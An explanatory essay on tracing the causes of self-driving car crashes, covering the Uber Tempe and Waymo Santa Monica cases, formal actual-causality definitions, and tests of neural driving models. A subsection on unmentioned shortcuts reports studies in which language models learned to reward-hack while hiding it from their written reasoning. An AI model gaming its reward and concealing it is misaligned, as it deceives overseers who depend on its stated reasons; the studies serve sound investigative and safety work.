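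Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g there. If it had braked that hard from the start, it would have stopped in 19.31² / (2 × 9.02) ≈ 20.7 metres, with 1.6 metres to spare.

The same method gives the impact speeds for braking that starts only after the one-second pause, when the car was travelling at 40.5 mph and was about 3.5 metres from impact.

| Braking | Starting 1.2 s before impact | Starting 0.2 s before impact |
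|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops | 36 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 37 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², rising at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 40 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², rising at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 40 mph |

The third row uses the jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash and assumes that its limit on deceleration stayed the same.

These figures are idealised. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, and a delay of 0.08 seconds would use up the 1.6 metres to spare. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would reach the point of impact at about 14 mph. The calculation also ignores that the car was already slowing gently for its turn, which is why two figures in the last column are higher than the actual impact speed of 39 mph. Including that slowdown reduces the 35 mph figure to about 31.

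The calculation also treats Herzberg as stationary at the point of impact, although she was walking. Braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by more than 0.4 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved another 0.6 metres in that time, which might have turned a direct hit into a glancing one or a near miss.

Even with these uncertainties, the table shows a problem with changing only one thing. If investigators had removed the pause but kept Uber's braking limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. If they had kept the pause and allowed full braking, it would have hit her at about 36. Each test alone suggests that its rule hardly mattered, yet removing both rules might have stopped the car. Investigators therefore need to test combinations as well as single changes. (How to assign causes in such cases is covered under "Deciding which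 factors count as causes".)

### Narrowing down what to test

Ten possible changes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which needs many runs. Investigators need some way to decide which ones to try.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for likely causes of an accident in the recorded messages between a driving system's modules, without rerunning anything. It first removes the parts of the recording that seem unrelated to the accident. In tests, this cut the recordings by 62% while keeping 94% of the frames that the researchers considered critical.

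It then compares the software's predictions with what the other road users went on to do, which it takes from later in the recording. It checks for errors in this order:

1. The software dismissed another road user as irrelevant.
2. It predicted the wrong path for that road user.
3. It chose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as overtaking at a junction.
4. It planned an unsafe speed.
5. The car failed to follow the plan, for example because it skidded.

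ACAV found at least one of these errors in 103 of 110 simulated accidents involving Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers then introduced eight faults into Apollo, one at a time, and collected 1,206 more accident recordings. ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96% of accidents due to prediction faults and 86% of those due to planning faults.

The second experiment is the better test, because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. But some of those faults were crude. One made the software ignore every road user it detected, which is much easier to spot than a classifier that switches back and forth between two labels. The researchers acknowledge that the faults they introduced don't reflect the ones in real systems.

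ACAV also treats an error as the main cause if it lasts significantly longer than the others. This rule is questionable because a brief error can matter more than a long one. In the first experiment, ACAV listed loss of control as a cause in all 103 accidents, which all took place in rain or snow. Only rerunning each accident on a dry road could show which cars would still have crashed.

ACAV's list has no category for perception errors. For the Tempe crash, it would probably have reported a wrong path prediction, which is correct but leaves out the changing labels that caused it. The tool also depends on messages between modules, so it would have little to analyze in an end-to-end network. It is most useful for suggesting which changes investigators should test first.

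### Comparing the car with a human driver

Another kind of counterfactual replaces the whole driving system with an attentive person, as the NTSB did for the Tempe crash. Drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes while going round a bend, so an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the crash site. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

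This estimate seems too cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. Of the 243 feet (74 metres), the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. It would have taken 2.7 seconds to cover the other 53 metres at that speed, so an attentive driver would have had almost a second longer to react than the NTSB allowed. This strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have made a difference.

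After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The unnamed model in the post was probably NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), which predicts when an alert driver would react to a threat. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both. The company says ReD can model how a driver anticipates a risk before it becomes an emergency.

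The NTSB has confirmed that the car was initially traveling at 17 mph and that it braked, but its preliminary account does not include an impact speed or assess the comparison with a human driver. According to the account, the child had got out of the last of five queued vehicles, and the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

If Waymo's figures are right, its car's advantage came from braking slightly earlier. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in about 0.26 seconds, so the claim depends on a fairly small difference in reaction time. Because people's reaction times vary, Waymo's post should give a range of impact speeds for the human instead of the single figure of 14 mph.

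The comparison also starts the human at 17 mph, and critics object that a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes Koopman's observation that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that one has to ask how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the surroundings. The cues in Santa Monica included the drop-off hour, other children nearby, and a crossing guard on duty.

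Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed matters. If the car had started braking at the same place and just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The car had just left a 15 mph zone. If the modelled human, who brakes 0.26 seconds later than Waymo's car, had approached at about 13 mph, the impact would also have been at 6 mph. At just under 12 mph, the human would have avoided hitting the child. These calculations are rough because they use rounded speeds and assume that the child appears when the car is in the same place. But they suggest that driving 4 mph more slowly would have reduced the human's impact speed as much as Waymo's quicker reaction did.

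Waymo's claim and the critics' objection can therefore both be right. The car may have reacted better than an attentive person would have in its position, and still have approached too fast for a street full of children. NHTSA is examining whether the approach was too fast.

ReD might be able to address both if it can choose its own approach speed, but the published evidence for it doesn't yet cover such a case. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying model on three kinds of conflict: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to fit human behaviour in the first two situations, and the model closely reproduced human behaviour in the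 third without further adjustment. That is a good sign that it can generalise, but matching how people drove in experiments does not establish how a careful driver would behave outside a school.

Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo, which has a stake in the benchmark. The company has made the research code available for non-commercial use, so others can check the model. To apply it to the Santa Monica accident, they would also need the positions of the car, the child and the queued vehicles over time, but Waymo's post gives only three speeds.

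## Deciding which factors count as causes

According to the braking calculation for Tempe, the car might have stopped if Uber had dropped both its one-second pause and its limits on braking, but not if it had dropped only one of them. If investigators consider each rule separately and ask whether the crash would have happened without it, they will conclude that neither rule was a cause.

Under the but-for test, which courts use, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when two faults are present and each is enough to produce the outcome, or when a backup would have gone wrong too. Suppose a car's main computer steers it into a barrier, but a backup with the same bug would have done the same if the main computer had shut down. The main computer's command fails the test because the crash would have happened without it, yet that command plainly caused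 the crash. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the standard version, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it.

The NESS test, used by lawyers, counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. If two faults were each sufficient to cause an accident, both count as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the formal approach, which also requires investigators to write down how they think the factors fit together.

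### A formal definition of actual cause

A structural causal model describes an event with variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and the context supplies the values that the model doesn't explain. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, much as a counterfactual test changes one thing in a replay.

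The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular outcome, in 2001. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. In the 2015 version, M is the model, u is the context, φ is the outcome, and X is one or more variables with actual values x. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, and square brackets contain interventions. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

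1. **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and W had stayed as it really was, the outcome would not have happened.
3. **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.

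If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Investigators can solve the problem of the faulty backup by holding some facts fixed. The backup never steered the car, so they hold that fact fixed and remove the main computer's command. Nothing then steers the car into the barrier, so the command is a cause. Removing the bug in the backup changes nothing, whatever facts they hold fixed, so the bug is not a cause.

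The earlier versions also let investigators set the variables in W to values they never had, so too many factors qualified as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. The 2001 definition counted A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the prisoner's death.

### Three failed safeguards in Tempe

A small model of the Tempe crash needs four variables, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

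- **A:** The operator was watching the road.
- **V:** Volvo's emergency braking was switched on.
- **B:** Uber's software braked as hard as the car could as soon as it recognised the emergency.
- **C:** The car hit Herzberg.

If any one safeguard would have prevented the crash, the equation is

C = (1 − A) × (1 − V) × (1 − B)

In the accident, A, V and B were all 0, so C was 1. Changing any one of them to 1 makes C 0. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause, and also a cause under the formal definition. The operator's distraction has no special status in this model, although the NTSB named it as the probable cause.

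The equation is an assumption that the NTSB did not test. The evidence suggests only that each safeguard might have prevented the crash. The case for V also depends on the choice of outcome. It would be much stronger if C meant "the car hit her at 10 mph or more", because Volvo's simulated car was below that speed even in the versions where it hit her.

B also combines two of Uber's rules. Let P = 1 if the software paused before braking and L = 1 if it limited how hard the car could brake. Then

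B = (1 − P) × (1 − L)

Both P and L were 1. Changing only one of them leaves B at 0 and the crash still happens, so neither rule is a but-for cause. Under the formal definition, the pause and the limits together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. This result seems to be the right answer to the puzzle left by the braking calculation.

### Two faults behind one wrong prediction

The same pattern may have occurred earlier in the software. Let H = 1 if the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history when her label changed, G = 1 if it had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and M = 1 if it predicted her path wrongly. Suppose first that either fault was enough:

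M = max(H, G)

Both faults were present. If Uber had fixed only one, the other would still have produced a wrong prediction. Alternatively, the prediction may have gone wrong only because both faults were present, in which case the equation is M = min(H, G) and fixing either fault would have been enough to correct the prediction.

| Assumption | But-for test | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Either fault was enough | Neither is a cause | The pair is a cause, and each fault is part of it |
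| Both faults were necessary | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |

An investigator who used only the but-for test under the first assumption would conclude that neither fault was a cause, and an engineer who believed this might leave both unfixed.

The evidence doesn't show which equation is right. The NTSB listed both faults, along with the failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian, as reasons for the wrong prediction, but didn't say whether fixing one would have been enough. The missing goal did not always lead to a wrong prediction, since the software could use the observed speed of someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian. Keeping the history might not have been enough, given how the software handled Herzberg during its unbroken second of "bicycle" labels. To find out which equation is right, investigators would have to test each rule separately in the original software.

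### Degrees of responsibility and what is normal

Being a cause is all or nothing, but investigators often want to know how much a factor mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility, which is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters have to switch sides before one vote decides the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

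In the Tempe model, the operator's inattention and the disabled Volvo braking each have a degree of 1, while the pause and the braking limits each have 1/2. A degree of 1 means that fixing that factor alone would have prevented the crash, and 1/2 means that something else needed fixing as well. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what a person knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

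Investigators could use the same averaging when they are unsure of an equation. If they think there is a 50% chance that either prediction fault alone was enough and a 50% chance that both were necessary, the expected responsibility of the discarded history is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but the two probabilities are guesses, so 0.75 can easily look more scientific than it is.

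The but-for test does not limit the number of causes. The Tempe crash would not have happened if a burst water main had closed the road that night, so the absence of a burst main passes the test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone are not enough and adds a ranking of how normal different situations are. In a later version, investigators consider an alternative only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This rules out the burst water main but still lets investigators consider an operator who watches the road.

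"Normal" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do, and in the Tempe crash the two differ. Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road, but the NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. If normal means usual, staying alert for a whole shift may be abnormal, and the operator's distraction might no longer count as a cause.

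Whether Herzberg's crossing was normal also depends on what "normal" means. The median had signs against crossing, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch on one day in June 2018, although a musical event probably raised the number. Investigators should say which meaning of "normal" they are using, because the choice can determine whose behaviour they list as a cause.

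### Objections to the formal approach

The most damaging objection is that the answer depends on the variables. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and the same trick works on the two prediction faults. Add a variable N, which is 1 only if the missing goal produced the wrong prediction without any help from the discarded history:

N = G × (1 − H)

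M = max(H, N)

This model gives the same prediction as M = max(H, G) for every combination of faults. Because N was actually 0, investigators may hold it at 0. If they then remove the discarded-history fault, M becomes 0. The discarded history is therefore a cause by itself, and the missing goal is not part of any cause. A company that wanted to protect the engineers responsible for pedestrian goals could choose this model.

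Adding the label as a variable can have a similar effect, with better justification. The crossing goal would have applied only to someone labelled a pedestrian, and the software never gave Herzberg that label. If a steady "pedestrian" label would have been enough for a correct prediction, the wrong label is a but-for cause and the missing goal did not contribute.

Published models of the crash differ just as much. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), written before the NTSB had finished its investigation, fills gaps in the data with assumptions and examines whether Uber or the operator was accountable, and whether it mattered if the lidar worked. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) instead models Uber's hiring, training and procedures, and does not claim to have found the "one true model".

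Halpern accepts this dependence on the model and calls it a feature, because the variables show what the modeller cares about. That is a fair philosophical position, but it does little to help settle a dispute. A better defence is that a written causal finding also depends on a model, but one that readers can't see. With a formal model, investigators can publish their equations, let each party propose others, and report which conclusions hold in every version. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, add that a causal model built at the design stage can show which data a system needs to log. Such a model would also be harder to tailor to a particular accident, because it would be built before the accident happened.

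The definition of a cause is also open to dispute. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition is right, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that researchers have not found a universal definition and that some would rather accept several.

Computation is a more practical problem. To check one factor, investigators may have to try every choice of which other variables to hold fixed. With 20 others, that is 2²⁰, or about a million choices. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete even for a single factor, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Investigators can check a model with seven variables by hand, but the number of checks becomes a serious problem when each one requires a batch of simulator runs. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that finds approximate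 answers while treating the system as a black box.

Finally, deciding what caused an accident does not settle who is at fault. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60 kg. If 80 kg is enough to kill the fish, only the first company is a cause under the 2015 definition, because the fish would have died whatever the second one did. Most people would still consider the second company partly to blame.

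In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) decide which factors count as causes by separating four questions from negligence law: whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. In the Tempe case, for example, nobody followed Uber's policy that operators take a drug test after a crash, but this breach could not have caused the crash.

A program can also cause harm without committing a breach, and an attacker can arrange this deliberately. Du and Chen describe a malicious program that issues a harmful command only if an innocent program has sent it a message. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm, but their method clears the innocent program because it requires a breach as well as causation.

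### Questioning a car with a solver

A simulator can rerun a decision only for the cases somebody chooses to try. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, translate the program into logic so that a solver can check a whole range of cases at once. Their tool, soid, works like this:

1. The investigator picks a critical moment in the log. The tool turns the recorded inputs into equations, such as "the other car's turn signal = right".
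2. The investigator changes an input or replaces it with a range.
3. The tool traces every path the program could take with those inputs and writes the paths as one logical formula.
4. A solver answers the question. A "might" question asks whether the car does something in at least one case, and a "would" question asks whether it does so in all of them. If the solver finds an example or a counterexample, the investigator sees it.

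The researchers tested soid on a simulated crash. A car without right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the first car. They penalised the "standard" version heavily for crashes, rewarded the "impatient" one only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" one for crashing. All three made the same move in the logged event, so an investigator could not tell them apart from the log alone.

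The investigator could tell the three cars apart by asking what each would have done in different circumstances. With a different turn signal, the standard car would sometimes have waited, while the impatient and pathological cars would always have gone. When the investigator also varied the other car's position, the impatient car still went every time, but the pathological car sometimes waited.

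Questions about the signal took about 8 seconds each. Allowing a continuous range of positions raised this to between 139 and 280 seconds, mainly because the tool had to trace 19 paths through the program instead of three. Adding an irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time for the signal questions but added no paths.

The tool analyses the whole program, not just its learned part. In a second test, a decision tree that assessed health risks was correct, but the code around it mixed up metric and imperial units, so examining the tree alone would not have revealed the error. The tool found that a different body weight would have changed a patient's result from low to high risk.

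The soid tool would need major extensions to work on a company's current driving software. It handles only programs that always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't yet support deep neural networks. It also treats the surroundings as fixed while the car decides, so it can show that a car would have chosen to brake but not whether it would have stopped in time.

### Causes in learned policies and groups of agents

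Newer work applies some of these ideas to neural networks. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes a test of PlanT 2.0, an open-source network that plans a car's path from a list of nearby objects. The researchers removed one object at a time from a simulated scene and measured how much the driving changed. They concluded that an object's attention weight, an internal number that people often read as its importance, does not reliably reflect its effect on the driving.

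Removing objects one at a time is a but-for test, so it can miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. If two pedestrians are standing in the road and either would make the car stop, the car still stops when one is removed, and both look irrelevant. Investigators would also have to remove both together.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) goes beyond but-for causes and uses degrees of responsibility to help explain failures. Its running example is a self-driving car on a track with obstacles. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers systems that involve chance, where a cause may make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Its solver-based method found causes of safety violations in two standard control problems and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The method doesn't yet cover systems that sense only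 part of their surroundings, as all cars on the road do.

Other researchers look for general patterns in a trained system's behaviour. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random changes to a system's actions and learn a simple causal model of what makes it succeed or fail. They tried this on a pendulum and on a robot that plays table tennis. *CausalXRL* (2026) builds readable causal models from recordings of systems playing simple games. These models are meant to match a system's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning. Both methods could help investigators form good hypotheses by showing what tends to go wrong, but a general tendency does not prove what caused a particular accident.

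When several vehicles or programs are involved, investigators also have to divide responsibility among them. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) models a collision between an overtaking car and an oncoming car that speeds up. Both actions pass the but-for test, and the paper leaves blame to the law. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know that someone will later assess their responsibility.

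Du and Chen's system comes closest to a working investigation tool. Each program signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the system discards commands that never took effect, applies the 2015 definition to the rest, and reruns the event to confirm each cause. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best methods that use a language model to judge a log identified the right agent only 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

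When teams of language models solved maths problems, the researchers' own system assigned responsibility with about a third of the error of a standard method. In scenarios based on public records of robot accidents, it identified the responsibility that the researchers had built in. It also blamed nobody for genuine accidents, while the language-model judges always blamed someone. The same researchers created these scenarios, so independent tests would be useful.

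The guarantees depend on exact replay and on every influence passing through the recorded messages. Both conditions could be realistic in a warehouse where one company runs all the robots. On a road, drivers and pedestrians influence each other mainly by moving, and they don't sign or record their movements.

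## Tracing an error into the network and its training

The causal models of the Tempe crash take the wrong label as given, so they can show that it mattered but not why the classifier produced it. To explain the label, investigators have to find out which features of the scene led the network to it, and then why training made the network respond to them that way. Both tasks require access to the network, and the second also requires training records, which the car's recorders don't hold.

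### Changing the inputs

The simplest method is to change the logged inputs in steps and record where the label changes. This takes much less computation than replaying the whole event because only the classifier has to run. With ten levels of brightness, ten viewpoints, and the bicycle present or removed, each frame has 200 versions. Suppose the network labels the person "vehicle" only in the dark versions with the bicycle, and "pedestrian" in all the others. The combination of bicycle and darkness is then causing the error, and investigators can check how the training data covers people with bicycles in the dark.

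The changes have to suit the sensor that produced the label. In Tempe, every label after the first came from lidar, which supplies its own light, so darkening the camera images might have changed nothing. Removing some of the lidar returns would have been a better test.

Investigators should map the scores as well as the labels, because nearly any edit could flip the label when the top two scores are close. Engineers can also flip the label of almost any image with changes too small for people to see, so the useful edits are ones that could occur on a road.

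Removing an object cleanly is difficult. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the output of three editing programs, which averaged 3.40, 3.65 and 4.61 out of 5. The best program scored higher largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as ones where a vehicle was gone but the red glow of its taillights remained.

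*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) shows why investigators need control edits. Oh and Lee gave vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, videos from just before a collision and had them choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. One model changed its decision in 46% of cases when they masked the object that caused the accident, and just as often when they masked an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People mostly changed their decisions only when the causal object was masked.

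An investigator who masked only the causal object would have concluded that the model relied on it. These were fairly small open models, so a commercial driving system might do better.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the network's output. Many methods calculate this from the gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The maps are quick to make and easy to show to a jury, which is a problem because a map can look convincing even when it is wrong.

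The best-known check on a saliency map is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers and draw the map again. The map should change completely, because the network has lost everything it learned in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same map anyway, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Other methods passed, but this shows only that their maps depend on the trained parameters, not that they identify the reason for a decision.

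Oh and Lee compared maps with the position of the object that caused each accident. The overlap averaged only between about 8% and 20% of the total area the two covered. A low figure could mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the model was not using the object. The masking results suggest that the models made little specific use of it, but the maps alone could not have shown this. The tests on PlanT 2.0 showed that attention weights have a similar weakness.

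A map is therefore a reasonable way to choose which part of the scene to edit next. It shouldn't appear in a report as a finding unless an edit has confirmed it.

### Reading and altering internal features

Investigators who have the network's parameters can also examine the numbers it computes between input and output. Engineers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a property from these numbers, such as whether a person is present. If the probe correctly detects a person at one layer but the network's final label is "vehicle", that layer contained information about the person.

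A network may not have used the information that a probe finds in it. A large network carries many details that have no effect on its output, and a powerful probe can even compute a property that the network never represents in any usable form. As a control, engineers can train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. If that probe works nearly as well, the original result is only weak evidence of what the network learned.

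To test whether the network uses a feature, investigators have to alter it:

1. They run the network on the accident frame, where the label is wrong, and on a similar frame where it is right.
2. They copy the internal numbers at one layer from the successful run into the failed one.
3. They let the rest of the network finish and see whether the label changes.
4. They repeat this at other layers, and with numbers copied from an unrelated scene as a control.

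If copying a small group of numbers corrects the label and the control does not, investigators have good evidence that the error passed through that group. However, the method can create combinations of numbers that no real image would produce, and the network may respond to them strangely.

The same technique could help with mixed designs like Waymo's. Investigators could hold the readable object list fixed and change the embeddings to test whether the error could have passed through them.

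### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, generate a short explanation before they produce a path, for example that the car will move slightly left because a truck is blocking the right side of the lane. These explanations give investigators a stated reason for a manoeuvre, which other networks don't provide. However, a plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

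In some designs, the text cannot be the reason the system chose its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text. Investigators can check the design documents to see whether a system works this way. If the path does depend on the text, they have to test how much the text affects it.

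Manalu and colleagues ran that test on four models. They kept the images fixed, rewrote each model's explanation so that it called for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the path moved. Because any new wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. Changing the meaning moved the path an average of 3.3% as much as blanking the cameras did, compared with 15.7% for deleting the text or replacing it with filler. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but even the most effective rewrite had only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

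That percentage may understate the influence in an accident. The rewrite moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres and its endpoint by 2.1 metres, more than the paraphrase did. A difference of two metres can determine whether a car hits someone. The text is part of the cause in that model, but not a complete account of it.

The researchers also checked whether unedited explanations matched the model's own path. When AutoVLA's explanation gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure, which uses only the path's endpoint. A car that nudges left on a road bending right could still end up to the right. Even so, investigators should not infer an Alpamayo car's planned path from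 its text alone.

When the researchers removed the object given as the reason in a model's explanation, the new explanation consistently left it out. This is encouraging because it shows that the text depends on the scene, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and how its behaviour would change if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of driving paths (r = −0.1), but with only 13 models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

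The same researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations for one scene, and its path did not change. But the larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues found that the text influences this model on average. Both results can be right if the text matters in some scenes and not in others, so investigators should run the test using the scene from the accident.

Text can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Oh and Lee trained some models to write, before choosing an action, about how an accident could have gone differently. In videos without an accident, these models chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for models without that training. The training made them more cautious but no better at picking out the object that mattered.

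#### Shortcuts that a model does not mention

Training can make written reasons less faithful. The best recent evidence comes from a language model rather than a car. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, outside Google's production models, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote while reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

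Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so training pressure on the reasoning text is the likely cause.

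*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related result with open models. Penalizing a model for drifting too far from the original led it to take shortcuts while writing as if it were solving the problem.

A driving company could create the same problem by rewarding explanations that sound careful. The car might learn to write that it is giving way to a pedestrian when its path depends on something else. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by including a faithfulness score in a driving model's reward. This might help, but a model could also learn to raise its score without becoming more faithful, so investigators would need a separate test of faithfulness.

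*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check during driving whether a model's path agrees with its written reasoning. This is hard because the text refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. A log of mismatches would help investigators find where the two contradicted each other, although agreement would not prove that the written reasoning caused the path. Investigators should treat a written reason as a lead to test, like a witness statement, and find out whether the company ever rewarded the model in training for how its reasons read.

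### The training records

Even a perfect account of how the network computed "vehicle" would not explain why it had learned to. Investigators need these records for that:

- **Dataset versions.** The exact list of examples in the training run, with a hash of each, and the requirements that the collection team worked to.
- **Label rules.** The instructions in force when people labelled the data, each person's label and any disagreements. The rules might, for instance, class someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist.
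- **Sampling weights.** How often training used each kind of example. A dataset can contain thousands of rare scenes that the training program seldom selects.
- **Objective.** The error score that training reduced, along with any penalties or rewards, including those applied to written reasoning.
- **Seeds and order.** The starting parameters, the order of the examples, and the software and hardware.
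- **Checkpoints.** Copies from different stages of training, which can show when the error appeared.
- **Evaluation results.** Scores for each kind of road user and condition as well as the average, and the same for versions that the company rejected.
- **Release decisions.** Who approved the model, which results they saw and which known failures they accepted.

A list of 32-byte hashes for two million training images takes up 64 megabytes, so a company has little excuse not to keep one. The images themselves take far more space, and privacy rules may require the company to delete some of them. The hashes would still help establish which images it had used, but investigators could not use them to retrain the network.

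If the network in the car learned from a larger teacher model, as Waymo's do, investigators need the teacher's records too. (For networks that change after release, see "Controllers that keep learning in operation".)

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how the output would have changed if the company had trained the network on different data. Most methods build on the influence function, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write as part of this approximation:

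f̂(w) = f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

- **wᵢ** is the weight of training example i. It is 1 if training uses the example normally and 0 if somebody removes it.
- **f(w)** is the output of interest after training with those weights, such as the score for "vehicle" on the accident frame. f(1) is the output of the actual network, and f̂(w) is the estimate.
- **∂f/∂wᵢ** is the influence of example i, meaning the rate at which the output changes as its weight increases.

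To predict the effect of removing an example, investigators subtract its influence from the actual output. For simple models, the influence has an exact formula, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017:

∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

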